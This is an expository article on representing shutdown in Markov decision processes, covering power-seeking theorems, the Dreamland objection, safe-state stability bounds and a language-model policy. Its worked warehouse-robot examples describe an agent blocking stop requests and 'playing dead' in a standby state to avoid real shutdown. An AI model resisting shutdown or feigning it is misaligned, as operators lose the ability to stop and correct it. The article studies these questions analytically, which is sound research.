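# How shutdown is represented in Markov decision processes and related decision models

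## What a model of shutdown has to specify

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions, each of which affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, use MDPs to describe tasks, and AI safety researchers use them to study whether an agent would let people switch it off. An MDP is defined by states, actions, probabilities and rewards, none of which inherently represents shutdown, so a model of shutdown has to represent it using those parts or add a new one. Researchers have encoded shutdown in many ways: as a state that the agent can never leave, a set of safe states, the end of an episode, probability missing from the agent's predictions, an action that does nothing, an action that somebody overrides, a fixed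 payoff, a goal with its own utility function, or the length of the agent's history. Whether the modeled agent resists shutdown can depend on which encoding is used.

The question grew out of work, mostly since the 2010s, on agents that accept shutdown. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned that worry into a formal problem about an agent with a shutdown button. Later models included Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents (2016) and the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016, 2017). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved theorems about MDPs, and Elliott Thornley (2024) proved theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a critical review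 of these arguments, points out that researchers have used some of the formal results to argue that shutdown is hard to secure and other results to argue that it is not. By 2026 this work had reached practical testing. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, offers a way to turn any trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) into a shutdown evaluation.

### How a Markov decision process works

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, describe a Markov decision process as a loop. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and picks an action from those available there. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The same action in the same state can have different results, and the model assigns a probability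 to each. A warehouse robot might have states for its position, load and battery charge, actions for driving, lifting and waiting, and a reward of 1 for each step of work. A step can be any stage at which the agent makes a decision, so it need not last a fixed amount of clock time.

"Markov" means that those probabilities may depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state, which has to include everything from the past that still affects the future. So if an operator's request that the robot stop matters at the next step, the state has to record that request.

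A policy specifies, for each state, which action the agent takes or the probability of each available action. To compare policies, the modeller scores the trajectories that each one produces. This score is called the return, and in the simplest case it is the sum of the rewards. In a task without an end, this sum can fail to distinguish a better policy from a worse one. A robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step collects an infinite total, and so does a robot that receives 1 at every second step.

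Discounting can keep an infinite sum of rewards finite. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, so a reward r at step t counts as γ^t × r at step 0. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. Only the immediate reward matters if γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones as γ approaches 1. The discounted sum, called the return, is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy achieves the highest value.

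Sutton and Barto treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and even the computation of its rewards. By the same rule, the power supply and the stop button usually belong to the environment too. The agent is then only the part that chooses actions. The formalism assumes that this part is present at every step to receive a state and return an action, but shutdown removes it.

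### Four questions about being off

Every encoding of shutdown determines whether time continues in the model afterward, whether the agent still has choices, what reward counts from then on, and how much of the outside world stays in the model. Authors specify some of these in words and others only through their notation.

Time passes in the warehouse whether the robot is on or off, so a model has to specify whether the steps after shutdown count toward the return. Calling the off state "terminal" doesn't settle this, because the word is used in two ways. Turner and colleagues define a terminal state as one from which every action leads back to the same state, so the steps continue and each carries a reward. For Sutton and Barto, a terminal state ends an episode, a run of the task with a last step, such as one game of chess, and the next run starts afresh. The same shutdown scenario can also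 be modelled with or without later steps. The off-switch game originally had one round and no steps after it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recasts it as an MDP with three states: one in which the AI decides, one for the consequences of acting and one for being off, which lasts forever with zero reward.

In an MDP every state has a set of actions, so a state that represents "off" has one too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the common solution as a state that can only lead back to itself, so that the policy's choice there changes nothing. A modeler can also give the agent real options while it is off, which may be a fair description of a machine in a safe mode that still runs its cooling and diagnostics. Another possibility is to let the agent go on choosing while somebody else determines what actually happens.

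The modeller has to choose the difference between the reward for being on and the reward for being off, because only that difference affects what the agent should do. A reward of zero after shutdown is not neutral, even though a robot that is off does no work. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so every comparison between policies stays the same. (Sutton and Barto leave the proof as an exercise.) For example, suppose a model gives a reward of 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of being off. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these to 0 and −1 but leaves the decision problem the same.

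A model of shutdown also has to specify what happens to the outside world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines an action OFF that leads from any state to a single "null" state, with reward 0 from then on. This definition is unusually explicit about time and reward, but it discards everything else. The null state is the same whether a robot stopped in an empty aisle or with a pallet in the air. For a different result in the same paper, Nayebi defines the off states as those that shutdown leads to from each state of the world, and the payoff of a shutdown depends on the state in which it happens. The off states can then differ according to the robot's surroundings.

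Some requirements on shutdown make no sense without those facts. Carey and Everitt (2023), as summarized in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), require among other things that a shutdown not cause harm, and nobody can check this in a model that no longer represents the warehouse. Soares and colleagues considered a similar case, in which an agent receives the stop signal while controlling heavy machinery on a building site.

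A modeler can settle all four questions without having considered them. Sutton and Barto's chapter includes a recycling robot that collects empty cans in an office and has two states, high battery and low battery. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may run out, and the robot then has to shut down and wait for rescue. The transition table represents this as a single step from low to high with a reward of −3. The shutdown therefore lasts one time step, however long the rescue takes. The robot makes no choices while it is off, because no state represents being off, and the model tracks only the battery's charge. These choices suit a lesson about battery management, but not a study of whether a robot avoids shutdown, because this robot is always back at work, fully charged, one step later.

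### The warehouse robot

The following example is small enough to solve by hand, and it can be encoded in different ways without changing the story. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it works, and γ is 0.9. At step 0 a stop request arrives, and the robot does no work during that step while it chooses whether to comply or block the request. If it complies, it receives a reward of 0 at step 0 and is off from step 1. If it blocks the request, it receives a reward of −2 at step 0 and works at every step from step 1 onward, forever.

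The example separates the shutdown request (the order to stop, at step 0) from the shutdown event (the robot being off, from step 1). Blocking always succeeds and nobody asks a second time, whereas in Thornley's model the agent can only make a press of the button more or less likely. The robot also learns nothing new about its work from the request. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects to this kind of simplification because a human's request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and it ought to change what the agent expects. The objection is fair for realistic agents, but the example leaves that evidence out so that only the encoding can affect the answer.

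The value of working from step 1 onwards, seen from step 0, is the sum

W = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term:

0.9 × W = 0.81 + 0.729 + …

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.1 × W = 0.9, so W = 9. Blocking has an undiscounted penalty of 2 at step 0, so its value is −2 + 9 = 7.

Two formulas from Sutton and Barto give the same number. A reward of 1 at every step, starting immediately, is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the work is worth 10 to a robot already standing at step 1. The return at any step equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the return at step 0 is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. It is easy to confuse the value of the work at step 1, which is 10, with its value discounted to step 0, which is 9.

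Most of the 9 comes early. The robot earns about 2.44 in the first three steps of work, which is already more than the 2 it loses by blocking, and about 7.9 in the first twenty. The value of blocking is −2 + γ/(1 − γ), so it is sensitive to γ, equaling −1 if γ is 0.5 and 97 if γ is 0.99. With γ fixed at 0.9, the value is 7 however the model defines "off", because a robot that blocks is never off.

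| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step t | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9^t | |
| Reward if the robot blocks | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Reward if the robot complies | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The bottom row is the trouble. A robot that maximises its return blocks the request if complying is worth less than 7, complies if complying is worth more, and has no reason to prefer either action if the two are equal. Suppose that the clock runs on, and write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards that count at steps 1, 2, 3 and onwards while the robot is off. Complying is then worth

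0.9 × r₁ + 0.81 × r₂ + 0.729 × r₃ + …

The story specifies that the robot earns 1 when it works, but it doesn't specify the rewards after shutdown. If the clock stops at shutdown, those rewards do not exist, and the modeler has to specify what replaces them. If the surroundings stay in the model, each reward r may depend on the condition in which the robot left the aisle. If the robot still has choices, the rewards may also depend on what it does next, and their sum has no value until the modeler specifies a policy for the robot while it is off.

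## Shutdown as a state that can never be left

One way to fill in the row of question marks is to add a state called "off", from which every action leads back to "off", and to give that state a reward r. The clock runs on, so the robot collects r at every step from step 1 onward. Complying is then worth

0.9 × r + 0.81 × r + 0.729 × r + … = 9r

Blocking is worth 7, so the robot blocks when r is below 7/9, or about 0.78, and complies when r is above it. If r is 0, the obvious value for a machine that does no work, complying is worth 0 and the robot blocks. If r is 0.8, complying is worth 7.2 and the robot complies.

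A robot with r at 0.8 would not switch itself off unasked, because each step of work still earns 1. Any r between 7/9 and 1 makes the robot accept shutdown without seeking it, which seems to be what an operator wants. This range exists only because blocking shutdown carries a penalty. If the penalty is c, the lower threshold is 1 − c × (1 − γ)/γ, which reaches 1 when c is 0. The threshold also approaches 1 as γ does, because a one-time penalty matters less against a long stream of rewards. With γ at 0.99, it is 97/99.

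This encoding leaves one number unspecified, and the robot's behavior depends on it. In the 2021 NeurIPS conference version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues left every reward unspecified. They held the environment fixed and asked what optimal policies do under most reward functions, where a reward function assigns each state its reward.

### Options without goals

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states rather than actions. They call a state a 1-cycle if at least one action leads straight back to it, so that the agent can stay there. An absorbing state, which they call terminal, is a 1-cycle that the agent cannot leave. "Off" is absorbing, while a charging dock is an ordinary 1-cycle because the robot can stay there or drive away.

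To describe what an agent can do without assuming what it wants, they count visits. The visit distribution of a policy lists, for each state, the discounted number of steps that the agent spends there. If the warehouse robot complies, it spends 1 step in the state with the stop request and 9 discounted steps in "off". If it blocks, the 9 goes to work instead. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding the results gives the return. (The penalty of 2 for blocking would need a state of its own in this format, so it can wait.)

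Rewards enter this calculation only at the end, so the set of visit distributions available from a state is the same whatever the agent's goal is. From "off", only one visit distribution is available.

POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals, measures how good a menu is on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution, R(s) is the reward for the present state s, V*(s, γ) is the value of s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

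Only one policy is available from "off", so V*(off) − R(off) equals (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × R(off), or γ/(1 − γ) × R(off). The factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels the fraction, so the POWER of "off" is the expected reward of a single state. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that is 1/2. Now take a robot at the loading bay that can either stay there or drive in one step to the packing station or the charging dock and remain there. Its best policy is to stay in whichever of the three states has the highest reward. The expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n + 1), so the POWER of the loading bay is 3/4.

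This is a thin notion of power. Thorstad points out that an agent with more of it is better able to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. The action that leads to more POWER is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often, because for most reward functions going through the state with more POWER is a detour. They therefore needed a separate argument about which actions tend to be optimal.

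### Orbits

The argument compares the reward functions produced by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose that "off", the loading bay, the packing station and the charging dock have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Assigning those four numbers to the four states in every possible way produces 24 reward functions, which form the orbit of the original one. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor it as oppose it. They also identify conditions under which the reverse claim fails, which means that the members favoring it outnumber those opposing it in at least one orbit.

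The proof relies on swapping the rewards of two states. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of "off" and the loading bay gives a reward function that makes the loading bay best. Different reward functions remain different after this swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favor the loading bay as favor "off". Members that favor the packing station or the dock add to the number that favor a state other than "off".

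For an arbitrary γ, the swap requires a good deal of symmetry in the environment. The options on one side of a choice must contain a copy of the options on the other side, meaning a set of options that matches them once the states are relabeled. In Turner and colleagues' running example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left or shut down. The room on the right has two states in which the agent can stay, and the room on the left has one such state plus another that the agent can only pass through. The options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, so at every γ, going right is optimal at least as often as going left, in the sense of "most" just given. Shutdown does not fit this pattern, because no relabeling can match it with the options in either room. An agent that enters a room first spends a step in an entrance state where it cannot stay, whereas an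 agent that shuts down spends every later step in one state.

Few environments have even this much symmetry, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Their results for agents that maximize average reward per step, the limiting case where γ equals 1, need much less. Only long-run reward affects this average, so the step at the entrance no longer matters and shutdown can be compared with the rooms. If an agent drives around for a while and then parks at the dock, its average reward is the dock's reward, and a one-off penalty for blocking a stop request has no effect.

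Corollary 6.14 of the paper applies to these average-optimal policies when an agent can reach at least two different 1-cycles. For any one of those 1-cycles, the policies tend to end up somewhere else. If the agent can reach a third 1-cycle, the opposite tendency does not hold.

### From the corollary to shutdown avoidance

The corollary is about where an agent ends up, not which states it passes through on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. The center is a 1-cycle, so average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever, but they may well cross it. A robot that enters "off" can never leave, so a robot that ends up anywhere else must never have entered it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is the conclusion that made the paper well known.

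Each part of that inference depends on the encoding. If "off" were not absorbing, the robot could pass through it and still end up at the dock with the same long-run average reward. If "off" were many states, a result about any single 1-cycle would not cover it. The swap exchanges the rewards of "off" and the loading bay, so the reward of "off" must be as free to vary as any other. The theorem does not cover a set of reward functions restricted so that "off" always has the highest reward, or always the lowest. The agent must also keep receiving rewards after shutdown. In Krakovna and Kramar (2023), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the agent visits the shutdown state only once, which puts shutdown at a different disadvantage from the one counted here.

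Turner and colleagues illustrate the conclusion with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters an absorbing "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze. They keep the rules of movement, discard the usual score and let the reward function vary. In the position they show, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, an average-optimal player does not go left.

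The corollary supports only the claim that the player tends to avoid the death immediately to its left, and Turner and colleagues word their conclusion accordingly. Because a "game over" state shows the final configuration, the game has many such states, and being caught in another corner of the maze counts as a different outcome. Some reward functions will favor that outcome, so the player may avoid the immediate death but be heading for another one later. If every death led to the same "game over" screen, the corollary would support the stronger claim that the player tends to avoid dying at all, even though the ghosts would be no more or less dangerous.

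### Counting in the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between "off" and three places where it can stay: the loading bay, the packing station and the charging dock. It can move between the three places but can never leave "off". If each of the four states has a different reward, the robot maximizes its average reward by going to the state with the highest reward and staying there.

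Of the 24 ways to distribute the rewards, 6 give the highest reward to "off", so shutdown is best in 1/4 of the permutations and the robot avoids it in the other 3/4. With n other places to stay, shutdown is best in 1/(n + 1) of the permutations, so the robot avoids it in a larger share of them in a larger warehouse.

Only the order of the rewards matters in this count. Their sizes also matter once the robot discounts the future and blocking carries a penalty. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, γ is 0.9, and the penalty for blocking is 2. The robot still complies when "off" has the reward of 1, but it now also complies when "off" has 0.9, because complying yields 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and blocking yields −2 + 9 × 1 = 7. It complies in 12 of the 24 permutations, twice as many as before.

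The figure of 3/4 is specific to this warehouse. "Most" guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least as many reward functions as shutting down is. Turner and colleagues (2021) left open whether the tendency would be stronger in an environment with many more symmetries. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a lower bound on the tendency's strength, with a larger share of settings leading to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

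### Dreamland

The count depends on how many states the modeler gives to each side, and Thorstad (2024) bases an objection on this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, each representing a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room of the earlier example, and Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every γ.

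In the warehouse, nine such states are enough to reverse the result. Suppose a robot that complies can settle in any of nine states of harmless sleep in Dreamland, while the three places to stay outside are unchanged. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in 9/12 of the permutations, so the robot accepts shutdown in 3/4 of the cases, which was previously the share in which it avoided shutdown.

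| States available after complying | Places to stay after blocking | Share of permutations in which complying is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 97 | 3 | 97/100 |

POWER changes in the same way. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, "off" had a POWER of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the robot at the loading bay. A state in a nine-state Dreamland has a POWER of 9/10.

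Thorstad presents the result as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They can accept that most artificial agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. In that case the danger is not durable, as he puts it, because designers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, and would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply. But if an agent treats Dreamland like a single off state, its behavior does not depend on how many states there are, so the fact that shutdown is a single state is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

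Dreamland is not very convincing as an easy engineering fix. A robot rewarded for moving pallets gets nothing from counting sheep, so it will block the stop request however many ways of counting sheep there are. Dreamland attracts agents only if rewards are assigned to states without regard to what those states are. The original result depends on the same assumption, so anyone who dismisses Dreamland for this reason must also reject the original count.

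The reply about the sophisticated agent raises a more serious problem for applying the theorem. If all nine sleeping states must have the same reward, they count as one, and the share for complying goes back to 1/4. But a robot might also value the loading bay, the packing station and the dock about equally because it is switched on in all three. By the same reasoning, those states count as one, which leaves two alternatives, on and off, and a share of 1/2. To get any particular fraction, somebody first has to decide which states an agent would tell apart, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

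Turner and colleagues could answer that the imbalance is real, because a working robot can bring about many different things that some goal might favor, while one that is off can bring about very few, however many states the modeler uses to represent being off. This is plausible, and probably what most readers take from the paper. But it is also a claim about what goals are likely to distinguish, so it needs support from outside the mathematics.

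### What permutations say about actual agents

Thorstad's other objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the states. An agent maximizes its own reward function, so what it would do under a shuffled version does not affect its choices. He describes an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2. It shuts down, even though it might prefer the room on the right if its rewards of 3 and 1 were swapped.

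In the 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that the permutations cannot represent the agent's own uncertainty about its reward. An uncertain agent already includes that uncertainty when it works out which action is best, so the permutations would add nothing. They must therefore represent other agents that designers could easily have built. He calls this assumption designer neutrality because it disregards the designers' efforts.

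Thorstad's example is a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. Thorstad denies that the man is lucky not to have the swapped values, since his upbringing and his capacity to learn did not work by distributing numbers over outcomes. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations of values that favor a crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an agent that prefers being shut down to harming people. If it can learn values reasonably well from reasonably good training, the number of harmful alternatives is little evidence of what it will choose.

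The best reply is that Turner and colleagues claim only a tendency across reward functions. They note that when they say "most", they count every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guide to what they will build. They suspect that finding a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard, but they do not prove it. They also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

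Read this way, the theorem survives Thorstad's objection. Some conclusions people draw from it, including a few of its authors' own, are less secure. The 2021 paper states that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In his thesis, Turner considers the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving AI. He replies that the vast majority of objective functions score plans that avoid shutdown more highly, and concludes that an agent would "very probably resist correction". Moving from most objective functions to "very probably" requires a premise about how likely each objective is, and counting permutations equally is a weak basis for one.

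*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including some that learn by interacting with an environment. Changing some parameter of these procedures, such as the reward function, can redirect them toward different outcomes. The extension answers the worry that no real system is optimal, but it does not address the Dreamland case, because the argument still compares the number of outcomes on each side.

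This counting isn't needed for an ordinary task reward. If a designer gives a robot 1 for each step of work and nothing for being off, then r is 0, which is below 7/9, and the robot blocks shutdown because it can't earn the reward for work while it is off. The orbit argument addresses a broader worry about systems whose goals nobody chose deliberately, and the missing premise about likelihood matters most for those systems.

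### What happens after the stop

Like Nayebi's null state, an absorbing state with one reward, r, is the same wherever the robot stops and whatever happens in the warehouse afterward. If the robot's reward depended on pallets delivered by anyone, stopping might reduce that reward very little when a replacement is waiting and a great deal when there is none. With an absorbing state, the modeler has to choose one value of r in advance for every case.

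Including the state of the world in the model also changes the count. Suppose the robot can stop at the loading bay, the packing station or the dock, and each choice leaves the warehouse in a different permanent condition. There are now three long-run outcomes with the robot off and three with it on, so shutdown is best in 1/2 of the permutations instead of 1/4. The extra outcomes come from describing the warehouse more fully. The robot chooses nothing after it stops, unlike the sleeper in Dreamland. A designer can also deliberately group several acceptable outcomes into a set of safe states.

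The encoding also rules out a restart. An operator may stop a robot to repair it and then switch it on again, and an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward loses nothing from such a pause. A discounting agent loses some reward, but it may be too little to make resistance worthwhile. With r at 0 and γ at 0.9, the warehouse robot blocks a permanent stop. If it knows that it will be off only at steps 1 and 2, it complies, because it loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 by complying and would lose 2 by blocking. A third step off raises the loss from complying to about 2.44, so the robot blocks.

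## Shutdown as a set of safe states

An operator may not mind whether a robot stops at the loading bay or the charging dock, as long as it stops. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can never leave once it enters. They call these states safe and use them to study whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different setting.

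The modeler defines the safe set by labeling some of the states. The rewards and transitions still determine what the agent does, so the labels cannot make an agent more willing to stop, but they change what the modeler measures. For example, if all the sleeping states of Thorstad's Dreamland are in the set, the modeler measures only whether and when the agent enters the set, and the number of sleeping states no longer matters.

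### Choosing the set

Gunter and colleagues let the modeler choose the set of safe states to suit the scenario. It could contain the states in which the agent has switched itself off, or those in which it has handed control to people for the rest of the run. The modeler can also add conditions, so that a stop counts only if it comes within five minutes of deployment, or only if the agent has created no remote subagents (other agents that work for it elsewhere). If the condition is that stopping does no harm, a robot that stops with a pallet in the air has not reached a safe state.

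An agent that has stopped may leave behind work that it delegated, scheduled or launched, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*. The condition about subagents addresses this practical problem, but Gunter and colleagues concede that the creation of subagents may be hard to quantify.

The state has to record whatever a condition depends on, so a model with a five-minute limit has to include a clock. If each step lasts one second, each situation in the warehouse becomes about 300 states.

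### Time to shutdown

Gunter and colleagues' first measure of safety is the expected number of steps before the agent reaches the safe set. They apply it to every near-optimal policy, because a developer may not know which policy a capable agent will follow. A policy is ε-optimal if, in every state, its value is less than ε below the best achievable value. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if, from every starting state, every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set in at most N steps on average.

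This test is demanding because it uses the worst starting state. The robot from the earlier example complies with the stop request when the reward for each step off is 0.8. But its model includes the state of working after a blocked request, and the robot never stops from there, so it fails the test for every finite N. The five-minute condition has the same problem, because a robot that is still running after six minutes can no longer stop within five. Gunter and colleagues also define a version with a fixed distribution of starting states, which avoids this problem, but their theorem about near-optimal policies uses the worst case.

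A smaller warehouse is (2, 0.05)-safe. Its robot has one pallet to deliver. At each step the robot can wait, for a reward of 0, or deliver the pallet and stop, for a reward of 1. Its two stop commands, "power off" and "sleep", both lead to "off", where the reward is 0 forever. With γ at 0.9, delivering immediately is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. A policy that stays within 0.05 of optimal can wait with a probability of at most about 0.34 at each step, so it reaches "off" in at most about 1.5 steps on average, within the limit of 2.

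### How similar two models are

To compare the test setting with the new one, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric, a measure of distance between states that comes from Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar places. The distance between states s and s′ is

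d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [c_R × |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P(s′, a))]

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability distribution over next states. W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the states, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving a unit of earth between two states takes work equal to the distance d between them, so d appears on both sides of the equation. Ferns and colleagues proved that a solution exists. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T is at least γ. Here c_R can be 0.1 and c_T can be 0.9.

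In the one-pallet warehouse, delivering earns 1 in the working state and 0 in "off", and the robot ends up in "off" either way. Delivery therefore contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Waiting contributes slightly less, so the distance between the two states is 0.1.

This metric is useful because states that are close have similar optimal values, as Tao, Xu and You (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*. To compare two MDPs, Gunter and colleagues apply the same formula to pairs of states from different models. They match each state in either model with the closest state in the other, and take the largest distance between matched states as the distance between the models.

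### The stability theorem

Gunter and colleagues prove that for any (N, ε)-safe MDP, there is a threshold t between 0 and 1 such that a second MDP is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it is less than t away from the first and its own safe set is isolated. A safe set is isolated if every state outside it is more than √t away from every state inside it. For the one-pallet warehouse, this guarantees that in a similar enough warehouse with an isolated safe set, every policy within 0.025 of optimal stops in at most three steps on average.

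The proof takes a near-optimal policy in the new MDP and finds the corresponding policy in the old one. The corresponding policy may be slightly further from optimal, so the theorem covers only policies within ε/2 of optimal. Because the old MDP is safe, the corresponding policy stops in at most N steps on average. The transition probabilities under the two policies differ so little that the policy in the new MDP takes at most one step longer on average. A smaller threshold can make both the extra step and the reduction in ε as small as the modeler likes.

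The theorem guarantees that t exists, but t may be tiny, particularly for agents that take a long time to stop. A robot with a 1/100 chance of stopping at each step takes 100 steps on average. If that chance falls by about 0.0001, to 1/101, the robot takes 101 steps on average, which uses up the whole allowance of one extra step. For a robot that takes 2 steps on average, the chance of stopping can fall from 1/2 to 1/3 before the average rises by one step.

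Distances are also slow to compute. Gunter and colleagues cite a worst-case running time that grows slightly faster than n⁵ for two models with n states each, so ten times as many states can take more than 100,000 times as long. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) presents a faster method than the standard one, but it still requires an explicit model of the states and transitions.

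### Playing dead

Suppose that in a new warehouse the "sleep" command leads to a standby state instead of "off". Each step in standby gives a reward of 0, and with a small probability δ the robot wakes and finds another pallet to deliver. "Power off" works as before. If δ is 0.001, the robot sleeps for 1,000 steps on average, and someone who watches it for 100 steps will see it wake in fewer than one run in ten.

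The distance between standby and "off" is less than 0.9δ, as is the distance between the old warehouse and the new one. But choosing "power off" is still worth exactly 1, while "sleep" is worth about 1.008 because it leaves a chance of another delivery. The optimal robot delivers its pallet, goes to sleep, wakes up for the next delivery and repeats the cycle. It never reaches "off", so its expected time to shutdown has gone from one step to infinity.

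Making δ smaller doesn't help, because even with δ at one in a million, when the two warehouses are almost identical, sleeping is still slightly better than powering off. A robot that uses "power off" is also close to optimal and stops on time, but the guarantee covers every near-optimal policy, so a single one that doesn't stop on time makes it false. The isolation condition excludes this case. If standby is less than t away from "off", it cannot also be more than √t away, because √t is larger than t when t is below 1.

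Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" or "deceptive hibernation". They compare it to the behavior of digital organisms in evolution experiments, citing *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). In their construction, every transition that used to lead to the terminal state leads to the playing-dead state instead, so no policy can reach the terminal state from outside. The warehouse version shows that an agent can choose to enter the playing-dead state without intending to deceive anyone.

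The isolation condition is hard to satisfy for real machines because people can restart them. If operators restart a robot once every 1,000 steps on average, "off" has the same transitions as standby. The transition probabilities don't record who decides on the restart, which is what matters to the operators. Gunter and colleagues can avoid the problem by treating a restart as the beginning of a new run, but the modeler then has to decide which wake-ups count as restarts.

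The metric can also exaggerate differences. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the one-pallet warehouse changes no decision, but moves the model a distance of 1. Adding standby with δ = 0.001 destroys the guarantee, but moves the warehouse model less than 0.001. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with multiplying rewards by a constant, and suggest rescaling the two reward functions to find the best match.

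### A language model as the policy

Gunter and colleagues' second model needs no reward function, because the policy is a known language model. The language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the probabilities the language model assigns to the possible next tokens are the policy. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that one of the language model's layers uses to represent its input) and any facts about the world that the language model cannot observe. The transition function determines which input the language model receives next.

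A language model gives almost every token some probability, so requiring it to stop with certainty would be too strict. Safety in this decision model is therefore the probability of eventually reaching the safe set from a given distribution of starting states. Developers can estimate this probability by running the system many times, even with a condition such as the five-minute limit.

If a user rewords a question, the embedding moves slightly and the model's token probabilities change. Gunter and colleagues measure a change to the MDP by how far the states move, weighted by the number of states and a limit on how quickly the policy can change, plus the total change in the transition probabilities. If the change is small enough,

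loss of safety < k × (1 + k) × number of safe states × size of change, where k = 1/(1 − λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among the states from which the agent can still reach the safe set. In the long run, it is roughly the share of the remaining probability that stays among those states at each step, so a larger λ means the system settles more slowly. With λ at 0.9 and one safe state, the multiplier is 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of size 0.001 reduces the probability of stopping by less than 0.11. With λ at 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100 and the bound for the same change is 10.1, which doesn't limit the reduction because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

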